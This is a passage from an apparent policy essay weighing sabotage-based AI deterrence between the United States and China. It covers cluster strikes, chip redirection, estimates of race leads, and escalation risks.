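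Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful without preventing superintelligence. They hope it would delay the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement. A state that kept racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which would leave less for research. They also say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. Redirection would do little to counter a blockade of that length, because it only reassigns existing, aging chips.

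Defenders of deterrence can also argue that even a short delay matters in a close race. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. A one-month interruption would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a three-month interruption would use up all of it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that if AI systems begin to speed up their own development, the side that is slightly behind could end up with far less capable systems.

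A second estimate also suggests that one cluster could matter in such a race. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing with a lead of about one to two years. If the lead grows with the logarithm of computing, a lab whose R&D capacity fell from 2.75 million to 1.75 million H100e would lose two and a half to five months of lead. That is at least as much as the whole American lead, but the loss would be that large only if the shortage lasted.

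However, Wildeford and Delaney point out that if China stays only months behind, no country may ever gain a decisive advantage, and China would have less reason to risk a war by bombing American data centers. The argument that short delays matter is therefore strongest when AI is improving so fast that a few weeks could decide the outcome. In the harsher test of the strike simulation, attacks made just before superintelligence caused the shortest delay, about six months, but six months might be worth more to a rival then than several years would be now.

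Redirection also has drawbacks beyond its effect on the training schedule. If the government takes the chips from a rival lab, the attacker could count that lab's lost research as a success. The rival might also sue, and its customers might leave for foreign services. After an attack on their country, most people would probably put up with slower chatbots for a few months. The other labs would be harder to persuade, because a few months matter as much to them as to the lab that lost its cluster.

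The critics have the better argument about a single strike against a single cluster, at least where the defender has a large fleet and has prepared. An attacker willing to do more poses a more serious threat. Delaney writes that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage the grid and electronics across the country, including the chips a government would want to redirect, and set AI back by years. Delaney puts the chance that threats or attacks of all kinds slow AI development by at least six months at about 25 percent, which comes from multiplying a 70 percent chance that China becomes sufficiently afraid of an American superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it then acts effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down.

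*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, partly to deter conflict. Rehearsed redirection would fit that strategy. A rival that knew the training run would resume within a month would have less to gain from destroying one cluster, but it might also decide that it had to destroy several at once.
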